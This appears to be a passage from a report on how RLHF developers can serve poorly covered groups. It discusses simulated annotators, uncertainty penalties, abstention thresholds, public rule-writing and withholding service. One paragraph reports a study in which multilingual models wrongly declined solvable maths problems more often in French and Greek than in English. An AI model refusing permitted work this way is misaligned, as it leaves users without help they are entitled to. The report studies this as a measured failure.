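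A group's scarcity in the earlier training data did not reliably predict whether more of its data would help, and neither did the starting model's accuracy on the group. A better predictor was how separately the starting model represented the two groups. Alloula and colleagues took examples with the same correct label and compared the model's internal representations of them across groups, using total variation distance. This is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. If the distance is at most ε for each label and the developer retrains only the last layer, they prove that

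change in a group's accuracy ≤ 2ε + change in overall accuracy

when the groups' shares of the training data change. With a distance of 0.01 and an overall change of half a point, no reallocation could move a group's accuracy by more than 2.5 points.

In two larger radiology models, the images differed more by type of scan and camera view than by patients' gender or ethnicity. Balancing the data by scan or view raised average group accuracy by 2 to 3 points, but balancing it by gender or race did little.

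Alloula and colleagues didn't test the measure on preference data, where comparing examples with the same label is especially important. In the three-country example, people everywhere judge the same two replies, so the model's representations of the texts are identical across countries. A developer who compared only the texts would wrongly conclude that C's data adds nothing. But if each reply comes first half the time, then among pairs where the person picked the first reply, the secular reply came first in 70% in A and 30% in C, so the distance is 0.4. Finding this difference requires more than a handful of judgments from C, because small samples tend to exaggerate the distance.

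The measure can therefore help a developer decide which groups to study further after a pilot. Alloula and colleagues warn that others could misuse the result to avoid investing in data from marginalised groups.

### Adapting from ten or twenty examples

Some reward models use other people's data to help learn an individual's preferences. *PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes each person as a mix of a few typical sets of preferences, called prototypes. The model learns the prototypes from everyone's comparisons. For a new person, the developer keeps the prototypes fixed and learns only that person's mixing weights.

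On a dataset of Reddit post summaries, ten comparisons per new person gave 91.6% accuracy, against 92.8% for people in the training data. An existing personalised method reached only 55.3% on new people. With 20 comparisons per new person, a version of PAL matched its accuracy on people in its training data. In a separate simulation, this took about 40 comparisons.

These numbers come from very simple preferences. In the Reddit test, each person wanted either longer or shorter summaries, and the comparisons only had to show which. Real preference data was less informative about the method, because a single prototype was enough to beat the best existing reward model on a large collection of choices between AI-generated images. Chen and colleagues suggest that such datasets contain little diversity because labellers often follow strict rubrics and a few people supply much of the data.

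Their theory keeps a place for a person's own data, which the bound for SharedRep-RLHF doesn't. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the error for a new person includes the term

√(K / m)

where K is the number of prototypes and m is the number of comparisons the person makes. A person needs few comparisons when there are few prototypes, but never none. Another term shrinks only as more people help to train the prototypes.

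The method also fails for anyone whose preferences aren't a mix of the prototypes. If every prototype comes from people in A who favour secular replies, no mix of them favours the faith-based reply. A person in C who wants that reply would be badly served even after 2,000 comparisons. Few-example adaptation can reduce the number of comparisons each person makes, but some of the people who train the prototypes must still share C's tastes.

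### Simulated annotators

A developer can also describe a person to a language model and ask it to choose as that person would, which is called persona prompting. The wrong measure can easily make such a simulator look better than it is. In *Distributionally-Verifiable Rewards for Human-Behavior Simulation*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave a four-billion-parameter model up to 12 facts about each respondent to American opinion surveys, such as age, religion and income, and had it predict their answers. The table shows the results for respondents who weren't in the training data.

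| Simulator | Individual answers predicted correctly | Mismatch with groups' answers (0 is best) | Correlation with real group differences (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| National distribution for everyone | 46.4% | 0.007 | 0.00 |
| Untrained model | 39.9% | 0.169 | 0.22 |
| Trained to match distributions of answers | 47.2% | 0.008 | 0.08 |
| Trained to predict individuals | 51.6% | 0.104 | 0.30 |
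| Trained on individuals and group distributions | 52.4% | 0.068 | 0.33 |

Giving everyone the national distribution of answers produced the lowest mismatch, even though it ignores groups. The model that learned to match distributions was almost as good by that measure, but it reproduced group differences less well than the untrained model. A simulator can describe the population well while understating the differences between groups. Even the best correlation, 0.33, is low. Ma and colleagues tested one small model on one survey collection, so larger models may do better. But the researchers say that such agreement can't replace collecting data from people.

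Training a simulator to predict individuals' answers can also hide disagreement within a group. If 70% of people in C prefer the faith-based reply, a simulator that always picks that reply is right 70% of the time, while one that picks it at random 70% of the time is right only 58% of the time. A reward model trained on the more accurate simulator's labels would be trained as if everyone in C agreed.

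*Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić, 2026) compared eight language models' ratings of how polite emails were and how offensive Reddit comments were with ratings from a demographically varied set of people. With persona prompts, GPT-5.2's average offensiveness rating was off by 13.1 percentage points for people aged 18 to 34 and by 28.4 points for people aged 50 or over. For politeness, the errors were 3.6 and 12.9 points.

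Across the models, persona prompting gave the most variable results of three prompting methods and was often the worst. Mehrotra and colleagues also cite earlier research in which personas exaggerated the differences between groups and misrepresented minority viewpoints. Simulators can therefore err by stereotyping as well as flattening, so a developer can't assume which way the labels for C will be wrong.

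### Correcting simulated labels with a human sample

Prediction-powered inference combines many simulated labels with a small random sample of human ones. In its simplest form,

estimate = average of all simulated labels + average of (human label − simulated label) in the human sample

Suppose a simulator labels 10,000 pairs as a resident of C and picks the faith-based reply in 45% of them. Residents then judge a random 200 of these pairs and pick the faith-based reply in 70%, while the simulator picked it in 44% of the same 200. Adding the 26-point difference to the simulator's 45% gives an estimate of 71%. The simulator's bias cancels out if the residents are a fair sample of C.

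The simulator's ability to follow individual choices determines how precise the estimate is. Let ρ be the correlation between simulated and human labels on the same pairs. With plenty of simulated labels, and the best weight on them, n independent human labels are worth

n / (1 − ρ²)

Suppose people and the simulator each choose the two answers equally often. If the simulator matches 60% of people's choices, 200 human labels combined with the simulator are as informative as 208 human labels alone. That equivalent number rises to 267 at 75% agreement and 556 at 90%. With no human labels, the formula gives zero, however accurate the simulator is.

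Mehrotra and colleagues extend this method to groups by sending more of the human labelling to the people whom the language model predicts worst:

1. The language model labels everything, and a random sample of people labels a small part.
2. A second model learns to predict the language model's error from the annotators' demographics.
3. The next batch of human labels goes disproportionately to groups with a high predicted error, and the error predictor learns from the results.
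4. When the budget runs out, the final estimate gives less weight to groups' members who had a higher chance of selection, so that the uneven sampling doesn't bias it.

Human labels can reveal a mistake that all the language models share, and the welfare-aware method of Ding and colleagues could miss such a mistake. The test had a budget of 200 human labels out of 1,000. The table compares the errors, in percentage points, from random and directed labelling over 20 trials.

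| | Politeness, random | Politeness, directed | Offensiveness, random | Offensiveness, directed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels from people aged 50 or over | 9.2 | 12.2 | 21.6 | 25.8 |
| Error, ages 18–34 | 2.9 | 5.5 | 2.4 | 7.3 |
| Error, ages 35–49 | 2.5 | 4.6 | 3.6 | 5.6 |
| Error, ages 50 or over | 13.6 | 11.2 | 5.6 | 5.2 |

In both tasks, directed labelling helped the oldest group but increased the average error. It reduced the largest group error on politeness but increased it on offensiveness, from 5.6 to 7.3 points. On offensiveness, the youngest group became the one with the largest error, although it had lost only about two of its 87 labels. The weights that correct for uneven sampling may have added noise. Mehrotra and colleagues present the method as a way to improve results for particular groups, not as a general replacement for random labelling.

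They also acknowledge that their error predictor can't distinguish errors that more data would fix from disagreement within a group, so it would keep sending labels to a group like D in the earlier example. In simulations, using the predictor to direct labels helped only when people labelled at least 20% of the data. The study estimated average ratings and didn't train a reward model on preference comparisons, so whether the method would improve a reward model is untested.

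### What may count towards a target?

Data from other groups and simulated answers should count towards a group's training target according to how many of the group's own comparisons they replace. A developer can measure this by training one reward model on the group's comparisons alone and another with the other data added, then testing both on people from the group who supplied no training data.

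In the earlier learning-curve example, the error was 0.30 with 625 comparisons from the group and would fall to 0.27 with 1,600. If adding simulated labels to the 625 comparisons also lowers the error to 0.27, the labels are worth 975 more comparisons. But suppose the developer measured this improvement on 1,070 independent test comparisons, and the models trained with and without the simulated labels disagreed on a tenth of them. The improvement of 3 points then has a margin of error of 1.9. A cautious developer would count only the lower end, 1.1 points, which is worth about 220 comparisons. This credit applies only to the kinds of prompt in the test, and the developer has to measure it again when the simulator or the other groups' data changes.

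The comparisons in a checking target have to come from people in the group. If a simulator wrongly gives C the same preferences as A, a reward model trained on its labels will learn the same error and still appear highly accurate when tested against that simulator. Partial pooling with other groups' results can also hide errors. If a reward model is right 60% of the time in C and 70% elsewhere, pooling moves the estimate for C towards 70% and hides part of the gap that the check should find.

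Prediction-powered inference can extract more information from the human comparisons used for checking, but how much more depends on how well the simulator predicts that group's choices. If it predicts them poorly, the group will need nearly the full number of human comparisons.

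## What can be done when a group cannot be covered?

Suppose a developer needs 78 people from country C and has found only 31. Other groups' data and simulated answers haven't made up the difference. The best next step depends on why the developer stopped at 31. A larger budget may help if recruitment was too expensive. It won't help if residents of C disagree among themselves, and it could make matters worse if they have refused to take part.

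### Finding the cause

| Cause | How to recognise it | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Too few reachable people | Higher pay and new recruitment channels bring in almost nobody | Ask the people already taking part about a wider range of prompts |
| A price beyond the budget | More people would join, but at a price the developer can't pay | Move money from better-covered groups or share the cost with other developers |
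| Disagreement within the group | Choices stay evenly split as the data grows | Look for subgroups, or let each user choose |
| A legal bar on recording membership | People take part, but the developer can't lawfully record which group they belong to | Ask for explicit consent where the law allows it |
| Refusal | People or their organisations decline after learning what the data is for | Stop recruiting and ask whether any other terms would be acceptable |

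Too little data and disagreement among annotators are easy to confuse, because both make a reward model's predictions of what people will choose less certain. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen et al., 2025) distinguishes epistemic uncertainty, which comes from finite data and the model's design, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in what the model predicts. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) measures epistemic uncertainty by how much the outputs of several models differ, and aleatoric uncertainty by how much annotators disagree.

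A developer can make a similar check by training ten reward models, each on comparisons from a random half of a group's participants. If the models' estimates of the share of group C that prefers the faith-based reply range from 45% to 85%, the estimate depends heavily on who took part, so more participants would help. If all ten estimates for group D lie between 53% and 57%, D's members are probably divided, and more data would only measure the division more precisely.

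The ten models could also agree because they inherited the same bias from the language model they all started from. A fresh sample of people from D can reveal this. If these people choose the faith-based reply 70% of the time, the models are all wrong in the same way.

Singha's method penalizes both kinds of uncertainty by lowering the reward. For a divided group, that would steer the model away from any answer members disagree on, even if half of them strongly want it.

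### An order of responses

The next table lists responses from mildest to strongest. "Synthesis" marks a combination of existing ideas that is not established practice. The order of the steps and the last column are also a synthesis.

| Response | Standing | Move on when |
|---|---|---|
| Penalise uncertain rewards | Research proposal | New judgments from the group show no improvement |
| Stay closer to the reference policy | Established for all users together; a synthesis for one group | The reference policy itself serves the group badly |
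| Ask the user, or offer several answers | Questions are common in products; covering a group's range of views is a research topic | Users can't judge the options, or a wrong choice is dangerous |
| Abstain, or pass the case to a person | Established for classifiers; a synthesis for preferences | Reviewers can't keep up, or the group gets far less help than others |
| Write rules with the group | Developers have run public exercises; replacing a missed target this way is a synthesis | Members find that the answers don't follow the rules |
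| Approve an exception and publish the shortfall | Publishing limitations is established; the exception process is a synthesis | The exception expires without progress |
| Narrow the permitted uses | Established | The remaining uses also do harm |
| Withhold the service | Established for legal reasons; a synthesis for missing data | Not applicable; review the decision on a fixed date |

A developer doesn't have to try every step, and it can't write rules with a group that has refused to work with it. If a wrong answer about medicines could injure someone in C, it makes sense to start by narrowing the permitted uses.

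### Penalising uncertain rewards

Ordinary preference tuning treats estimated rewards as exact. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) gives the example of two answers with almost the same estimated reward, where the slightly higher estimate is much more uncertain. Both direct preference optimization and tuning against a reward model favour the answer with the more uncertain estimate.

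A pessimistic reward corrects for this:

pessimistic reward = estimated reward − λ × uncertainty

λ sets the strength of the penalty. One way to measure uncertainty is to train several reward models and compare their scores. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes two pessimistic ways of combining them: take the lowest score, or take the mean and subtract a multiple of the variance. Another way is to use the standard error of the estimated reward, which shrinks as data accumulates.

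In the earlier example of pessimism, the faith-based reply had an estimated reward of 1.0 ± 1.2 for people in C, and the secular reply had 0.5 ± 0.2. Each margin is two standard errors, so the standard errors are 0.6 and 0.1. Suppose also that the reference policy gives the secular reply 90% of the time and that β is 0.5.

| Penalty | Secular reply's score | Faith-based reply's score | How often the tuned policy gives the faith-based reply |
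|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 1.0 | 23% |
| One standard error | 0.4 | 0.4 | 10% |
| Two standard errors | 0.3 | −0.2 | 4% |
| Two standard errors, with four times as much data on the faith-based reply | 0.3 | 0.4 | 12% |

With a penalty of two standard errors, the faith-based reply ranks above the secular one once the developer has about three times as much data on it. The penalty shrinks as coverage improves, so nobody has to decide when to remove it.

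Tests of pessimism show gains in overall quality, but they did not measure how well a model served particular groups. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, trained a reward model on PRISM. For 805 prompts, they chose the best of 20 to 128 candidate answers, either by estimated reward or by the lower end of its confidence interval. Choosing by the lower end produced answers that a second reward model scored higher in 17 of 20 comparisons, mostly by small margins. Li and colleagues had found gaps between groups in that second model, Eurus-RM-7B, among others.

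Liu and colleagues' confidence intervals show how uncertain a reward model can be even with a dataset of 42,306 comparisons, some of them held out for testing. Two film reviews had estimated rewards of 0.494 and 0.472. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −1.138 to 1.183, so they counted the pair as a tie.

The paper's reward model suits groups with distinctive preferences poorly because it assumes that everybody shares one true reward and differs only in how reliably they choose the better answer, which the paper calls rationality. Training estimates each person's rationality score from their age, religion, location and other traits. If people in C consistently choose the faith-based reply while the shared reward favours the secular one, the model can only score them as irrational. Narrowing the confidence interval around the shared reward wouldn't help them.

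*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) uses a different measure of uncertainty. A small network learns to predict the reward model's internal representation of typical answers. Its predictions are poor for unusual answers, and the size of the error becomes the penalty. When the system chose among 512 candidate answers to school mathematics problems, the penalty raised accuracy from 71.5% to 81.1%.

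The same network, still trained only on school mathematics, also helped on BigBench-Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks. With 512 candidates, accuracy was 1.7% using the reward model alone, 11.0% with the penalty added, and 22.1% using the penalty alone. When a task is this far outside what a reward model can score well, ignoring its scores can work better than discounting them. The same might be true of a reward model trained on almost no data from a group, but the experiment didn't test that.

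This kind of penalty depends only on the prompt and the answer. If users in A and C send the same prompt, the faith-based reply gets the same penalty in both countries, even if the developer has plenty of data from A and almost none from C. To make the penalty differ between the countries, the developer would have to include the country in the prompt or estimate uncertainty separately for each group, as Mukherjee and colleagues do in their theory.

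The penalty can also be too strong. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) warn in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* that over-pessimism leads training to exclude good policies. The existing data from C can't show whether the penalty has wrongly excluded the faith-based reply, so the developer has to ask people in C to judge some of the answers the penalty rejected.

### Staying closer to the reference policy

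A developer can also raise β, the penalty for straying from the reference policy, when the user belongs to a poorly covered group. In the example above, with no other penalty, raising β from 0.5 to 2 lowers the probability of the faith-based reply from 23% to 12%, close to its original 10%. This method needs no estimate of uncertainty, and most developers already use such a penalty. But the higher penalty applies to every answer, so it also weakens what the model has learned correctly about C.

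The main objection is that the reference policy may serve the group badly. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains that the pretrained model is usually both the starting point for tuning and the reference for the penalty, so its biases can persist. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024), Xiao, Li and colleagues prove that the reference policy can pass on its bias even when the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly. In extreme cases, the tuned model almost completely ignores minority preferences.

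Suppose 70% of people in C prefer the faith-based reply, and the developer knows this exactly. If the reference policy gives that reply 10% of the time and β is 1, the tuned policy still gives it only 21% of the time. If β is 0.5, the figure is 38%.

Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the penalty with a reward for variety, so that the policy gives each answer as often as the reward model predicts people would choose it. In the example, it would give the faith-based reply 70% of the time. In their tests on two language models, this reduced the mismatch between the policy and the reward model by 29% and 41%. But the method relies entirely on the reward model, which is unwise when the rewards for C are mostly guesswork.

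Xu and colleagues offer another way to do without the divergence penalty. They train the reward model to give low scores to the answers a best-of-several policy would choose, while still requiring it to predict the recorded comparisons. On a summarisation task, this raised the rate at which best-of-several answers beat human-written summaries from 32.0% to 39.2%. A policy later tuned without the penalty moved far from the original data and still performed well. Their guarantee covers only policies whose answers are well represented in the dataset, so it offers little to a group whose preferred answers are missing.

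Before raising β for C, a developer should show some residents the reference policy's answers next to the tuned policy's. If the residents prefer the tuned answers, staying closer to the reference would make the service worse.

### Asking the user or offering several answers

When a user in group C mentions a loss, the assistant can ask whether they would welcome religious comfort. It then learns what this particular person wants, which no amount of data about C could establish. Asking adds a step to the conversation, and the assistant must either repeat the question each time or store the answer, which is sensitive personal data because it concerns religion.

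Asking users what they want only helps if the model can follow their answers, and RMGAP showed that reward models often miss a clearly stated preference. A developer can test this for C with far fewer people than a coverage target requires, because the test only has to check whether the assistant did what each user asked.

A reply that offers both kinds of comfort avoids the question. Wu and Bodhwani use "Overton pluralism" to mean representing the range of views that people hold on an issue. Under their criteria, they found four works that pursue it for a whole population and none that pursue it for a country or subgroup. They also point out that a varied set of answers may not cover the views people actually hold. The developer still has to ask some people in C which replies belong in the range, but doesn't have to measure how popular each one is.

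Both responses suit a group whose members disagree, such as D. They work less well when users can't judge the options, as with doses of a medicine.

### Abstaining or passing the case to a person

A system can also answer only when it is confident and pass the other cases to a person. The rule for deciding when it is confident enough can put small groups at a disadvantage. Vangala and Navya (2026) tested this in *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages*, using news articles in 16 languages used in Africa and tweets in 14. Their classifier gives each possible label a probability. Using examples with known labels, they set a cutoff that the correct label's probability should reach 90% of the time. If exactly one label reaches the cutoff, the system assigns it. Otherwise a person decides.

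With one cutoff for all languages, the correct label for news articles reached the cutoff 90.2% of the time on average, but only 77.5% in Somali. Using a separate cutoff for each language brought every language to within about one percentage point of 90%. The table shows the effect on 100 Somali articles.

| | One cutoff for all languages | A cutoff for Somali |
|---|---|---|
| Articles passed to a person | 10 | 43 |
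| Correct automatic labels | 72 | 54 |
| Wrong automatic labels | 19 | 3 |

The separate cutoff protects Somali readers from errors, but they wait for human review far more often. Languages on which the classifier was less accurate generally needed more human review. In Nigerian Pidgin, under 8% of news articles needed it. For tweets, the share was 35% in Igbo and about 85% in Amharic and Xitsonga.

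The shared cutoff did worst in languages the classifier had never seen. It let the system label 9% of Oromo tweets and 17% of Tigrinya tweets, and those labels were right 34% and 38% of the time, about as often as guesses among three labels would be. Separate cutoffs passed at least 95% of the tweets in these languages to a person. The system then labeled almost nothing in either language, which is better than guessing but still leaves their speakers without the service.

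According to Vangala and Navya, 100 to 200 labelled examples per language are enough to set a cutoff. Across repeated trials, the share of correct labels above the cutoff had a standard deviation of 6 points with 20 examples and 2 points with 200. The examples also have to resemble what users send. When the researchers set the cutoffs on one official part of the tweet data and tested them on another, the share of correct labels above the cutoff fell to 80% for Moroccan Arabic.

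Their classifier was simple enough to train in minutes on one processor core, and a stronger one would abstain on fewer cases. Other studies report a similar pattern, though. *More Capable, Less Faithful* (2026) tested language models with prompts saying that some mathematics problems might have no solution. The multilingual models then wrongly declined solvable problems more often in French and Greek than in English. *Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias* (2025) reports that models that match images with text abstain often in some low-resource languages, and attributes this to a shortage of training captions.

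The method is harder to apply to preferences. If 70% of people in C prefer the faith-based reply, both replies will reach a cutoff set for 90% reliability, even if the model has perfect information about C. The system would then pass every such case to a person. For questions of preference, it makes more sense to ask the user.

Reward models can also discourage an assistant from admitting doubt. *One Bias After Another* (2026) finds that reward models' accuracy falls by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer expresses uncertainty. A developer who wants the assistant to be more cautious in C may have to correct this bias first. The paper describes a method that reduced the bias in every model tested.

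Counting the cases passed on to people does not show how those cases are then handled. *READY or Not* (2026) argues for evaluating human review as part of the system. Suppose Somali speakers send 10,000 messages a day, 43% need a person, and each of those takes two minutes to review. The developer would need about 143 hours of review a day from people who read Somali. In those hours, the same people could make about 8,600 comparisons at one minute each. A developer that can find that many reviewers may not have a recruitment problem. Vangala and Navya recommend treating a high referral rate as a reason to collect more training data.

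A milder alternative to withholding an answer is to show it with a warning that the system is less reliable for this group or topic. Sargeant and colleagues compare the two approaches under UK law, using loan applications and predictions of reoffending as examples. If a system withholds uncertain predictions, some people get a decision supported by the model and others depend on an unaided official. If this happens more often to under-represented groups, a rule that looks neutral could amount to unlawful discrimination. Sargeant and colleagues consider warnings legally safer, though not free of risk, and say it is uncertain whether warnings improve decisions, since people often struggle to interpret them.

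### Writing rules with the group

A group of 31 people is too small for the target of 78, but its members can explain what they want and why. In Constitutional AI, a language model judges answers against written principles, and its judgments replace some of the human comparisons. One principle from C might be "After a death, ask about the family's faith before offering religious comfort." Such a principle can apply to thousands of prompts, including ones nobody in C has judged.

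In 2023 Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project tried this with the public in a project called Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 American adults contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on Polis, an online platform where people propose statements and vote on one another's. This produced the list of 75 principles that Sana and colleagues later used to compare their models. About half of the list's ideas were also in the principles Anthropic had already written. One of the new principles favoured answers that are accessible and adaptable to people with disabilities.

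Anthropic trained one model on the public's principles and another on its own. The two did about equally well on tests of language understanding and mathematics, and the public-principles model showed less bias on a test of social stereotypes. The comparison didn't establish whether any particular group preferred that model's answers.

The way such exercises choose principles can exclude what a small group wants. Polis sorts participants into opinion groups by how they vote, and the organisers favoured statements with support in every group. One way to measure this shared support is to multiply the groups' rates of agreement, so a statement supported by 70% of each group scores 0.49, while one supported by 95% of one group and 20% of the other scores 0.19. A proposal to prioritise the needs of marginalised communities divided the two opinion groups and didn't make the list.

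In August 2025, OpenAI published a similar exercise called collective alignment. It asked over 1,000 people from several countries to rank answers to contested prompts, then compared their rankings with its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. OpenAI found broad agreement, turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and adopted some of them. In Coyne's terms, the participants supplied evidence while OpenAI kept the authority to decide.

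Neither exercise was designed to cover a small group. A group that makes up 1% of the population would have about ten members in a representative sample of 1,000. For an uncovered group, the developer would have to hold the exercise within the group, perhaps with some members writing the rules and others judging whether the assistant's answers follow them. Thirty people working for two eight-hour days at $18 an hour would cost $8,640 before interpreters and travel. Comparisons from the smallest group in the earlier price example cost about the same, so rules make most sense when the developer is short of group members rather than money.

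The language model also has to interpret the rules, and a model that has learned little about C may be wrong about what counts as respect for the dead there. Written examples from the group help, but only members can tell whether the model interprets them correctly.

### Approving an exception

If the gap remains and the developer still wants to offer the service, someone should have to decide that openly. Otherwise a missed target simply disappears into an average. For country C, a record of the decision might look like this:

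| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target and result | 78 people; 31 took part |
| Margin of error on the question about shorter answers | 7.9 points; the target was 5 |
| Cause | Few adults in C use labelling platforms, and two local organisations had no capacity to help |
| Responses tried | Higher pay, a penalty on uncertain rewards, questions to users |
| Permitted uses | Translation, writing and general information |
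| Excluded uses | Medical, legal and bereavement advice |
| Approved by | A senior manager with no responsibility for the launch date, after hearing from residents of C |
| Expires | After six months, or at the next major model update if that comes first |

The approver's independence matters because the person responsible for a launch has a reason to accept the gap. An expiry date stops a temporary exception from becoming permanent, especially if someone more senior must approve any renewal. These details are a synthesis, and the right ones will depend on the organisation.

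Developers already publish limitations in model cards, which are short documents that describe a model's intended uses and test results. Meta's 2024 card for Llama 3.1 listed eight supported languages and said that the model had also been trained on others. Using the model in those other languages was outside its intended scope, and developers who adapted it to them were responsible for safety. Users could therefore see which languages were supported, but not how many people had judged the model's answers in each one.

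For C, a useful notice would give the number of people, the measured accuracy with its margin of error, and the uses the developer excludes. It should appear in the languages people in C read, and in both the product and a technical document. If the group is very small, the developer may have to round the numbers to protect participants.

A developer that measures C badly and publishes that fact may look worse than one that never measured C. Customers and regulators can reduce this problem by asking every developer for the same figures and treating a missing figure as a shortfall.

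### Withholding the service

Developers do withhold AI services from whole jurisdictions, but the best-known cases had other causes than missing preference data.

| Service | Place and period | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Italy, about four weeks in spring 2023 | The data protection authority objected to OpenAI's use of personal data and its lack of age checks |
| Google's Bard | European Union, May to July 2023 | The Irish data protection regulator wanted more information about privacy |
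| Meta AI | European Union, mid-2024 to March 2025 | The Irish regulator asked Meta to delay training on public Facebook and Instagram posts |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | European Union, October 2024 to March 2025 | Apple cited the interoperability rules in the EU's Digital Markets Act |

Meta's case comes closest to a coverage problem. In 2024, the company argued that without local information it could offer Europeans only a second-rate service. But when Meta AI launched in the EU the following year, Meta said it hadn't trained the underlying model on EU users' data. Local data evidently wasn't essential, though the launch doesn't show how well the service suited Europeans.

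These delays also show that withholding can produce changes. OpenAI restored ChatGPT in Italy after adding privacy information, a way to object to training on personal data, and an age check. Withholding worked there because the regulator had stated what it wanted and OpenAI could supply it within weeks. A shortage of willing annotators in C may not have such a quick fix.

The case for withholding a service from a group is strongest when people can't recognise a bad answer and could be seriously harmed by it. In the study of African languages, the labels for unseen languages were hardly better than guesses, and a user could not have known this. An assistant that gives medical advice of that quality shouldn't be available just because some service seems fairer than none.

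But people in C compare the assistant with what they would otherwise use, not with a perfect assistant. The alternative may be a worse chatbot, a search engine in a foreign language, or nothing. Suppose the assistant gives acceptable advice about government forms 80% of the time in A and 65% in C, and the alternatives in C do so 50% of the time. Withholding the assistant from C removes the gap between the developer's users in A and C, but leaves people in C worse off. If the assistant's mistakes are much more harmful than those of the alternatives, withholding it can be the better choice.

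Withholding also makes the shortage harder to fix. Without users in C, the developer gets no complaints, learns little about which prompts matter, and has less reason to pay for comparisons. Some residents will use the service anyway, in another language or through a connection that hides their location, and they won't see any warnings meant for C.

Coverage targets could encourage developers to abandon small groups. In the earlier budget example, achieving equal error across groups required spending 73% of the money on a group with 5% of users. A developer could meet all its targets immediately by dropping that group. To prevent this, the published results should still list any group from which service is withheld as an unmet target, with a date for review.

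Withholding one use is usually better than withholding the whole service. The developer could remove medical advice in C but keep translation and writing help. Withdrawing the whole service makes sense when the law requires it, or when the developer can't separate dangerous uses from the rest.

### When a group refuses

A group can have both data and technical skill and still refuse to share its data. In 2018, Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, asked speakers of te reo Māori, the Māori language, to record phrases for a speech recognition system. About 2,500 people contributed roughly 310 hours of recordings in ten days. Te Hiku used the recordings to build its own system and turned down outside companies that wanted the data. It has since reported transcription accuracy of 92%.

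Te Hiku regards itself as the guardian of the recordings, not their owner. Its licence is named after kaitiakitanga, the Māori principle of guardianship, and requires that any project using the data benefit Māori. Te Hiku imposes this restriction partly because New Zealand's schools once punished children for speaking Māori, and it doesn't want outside companies to sell the language back to those children's descendants.

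Indigenous data sovereignty is the broader principle that Indigenous peoples should control data about themselves, their lands and their cultures. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance set out the CARE principles in 2019: collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. They are unrelated to the cultural dataset also called CARE. Under these principles, a developer can't make up for a lack of authority by paying more for each comparison.

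Te Hiku's decision shows why a developer should record a refusal separately from a failure to recruit. Repeated offers may be reasonable after a failure to recruit, but they put pressure on a group that has refused. The decision was about speech recordings rather than preference comparisons, so it doesn't show what Māori people think about judging chatbot answers.

A refusal also rules out some substitutes for a group's data. A developer that simulates the group's answers or collects its members' writing from the internet takes much of what they declined to give. Such collection already happens. OpenAI's 2022 paper on Whisper, its speech recognition model, lists over 1,300 hours of Māori audio in the training data, and Te Hiku publicly objected.

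It isn't always clear who can refuse for a group. Suppose a community's council declines to take part, but 40 people from the community sign up on a labelling platform. Data protection law mostly treats consent as an individual matter, while the CARE principles give weight to collective authority. One possible compromise, again a synthesis, is to respect the council's decision on shared matters such as language, ceremonies and traditional knowledge, and let individuals speak for themselves on everyday matters such as how long an answer should be.

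People who decline to supply data may still want to use the assistant. The developer can ask them what they want in each conversation without keeping the answers for training. It can also offer the group's own organisation a way to test the assistant, keep the comparisons and decide which results to release.
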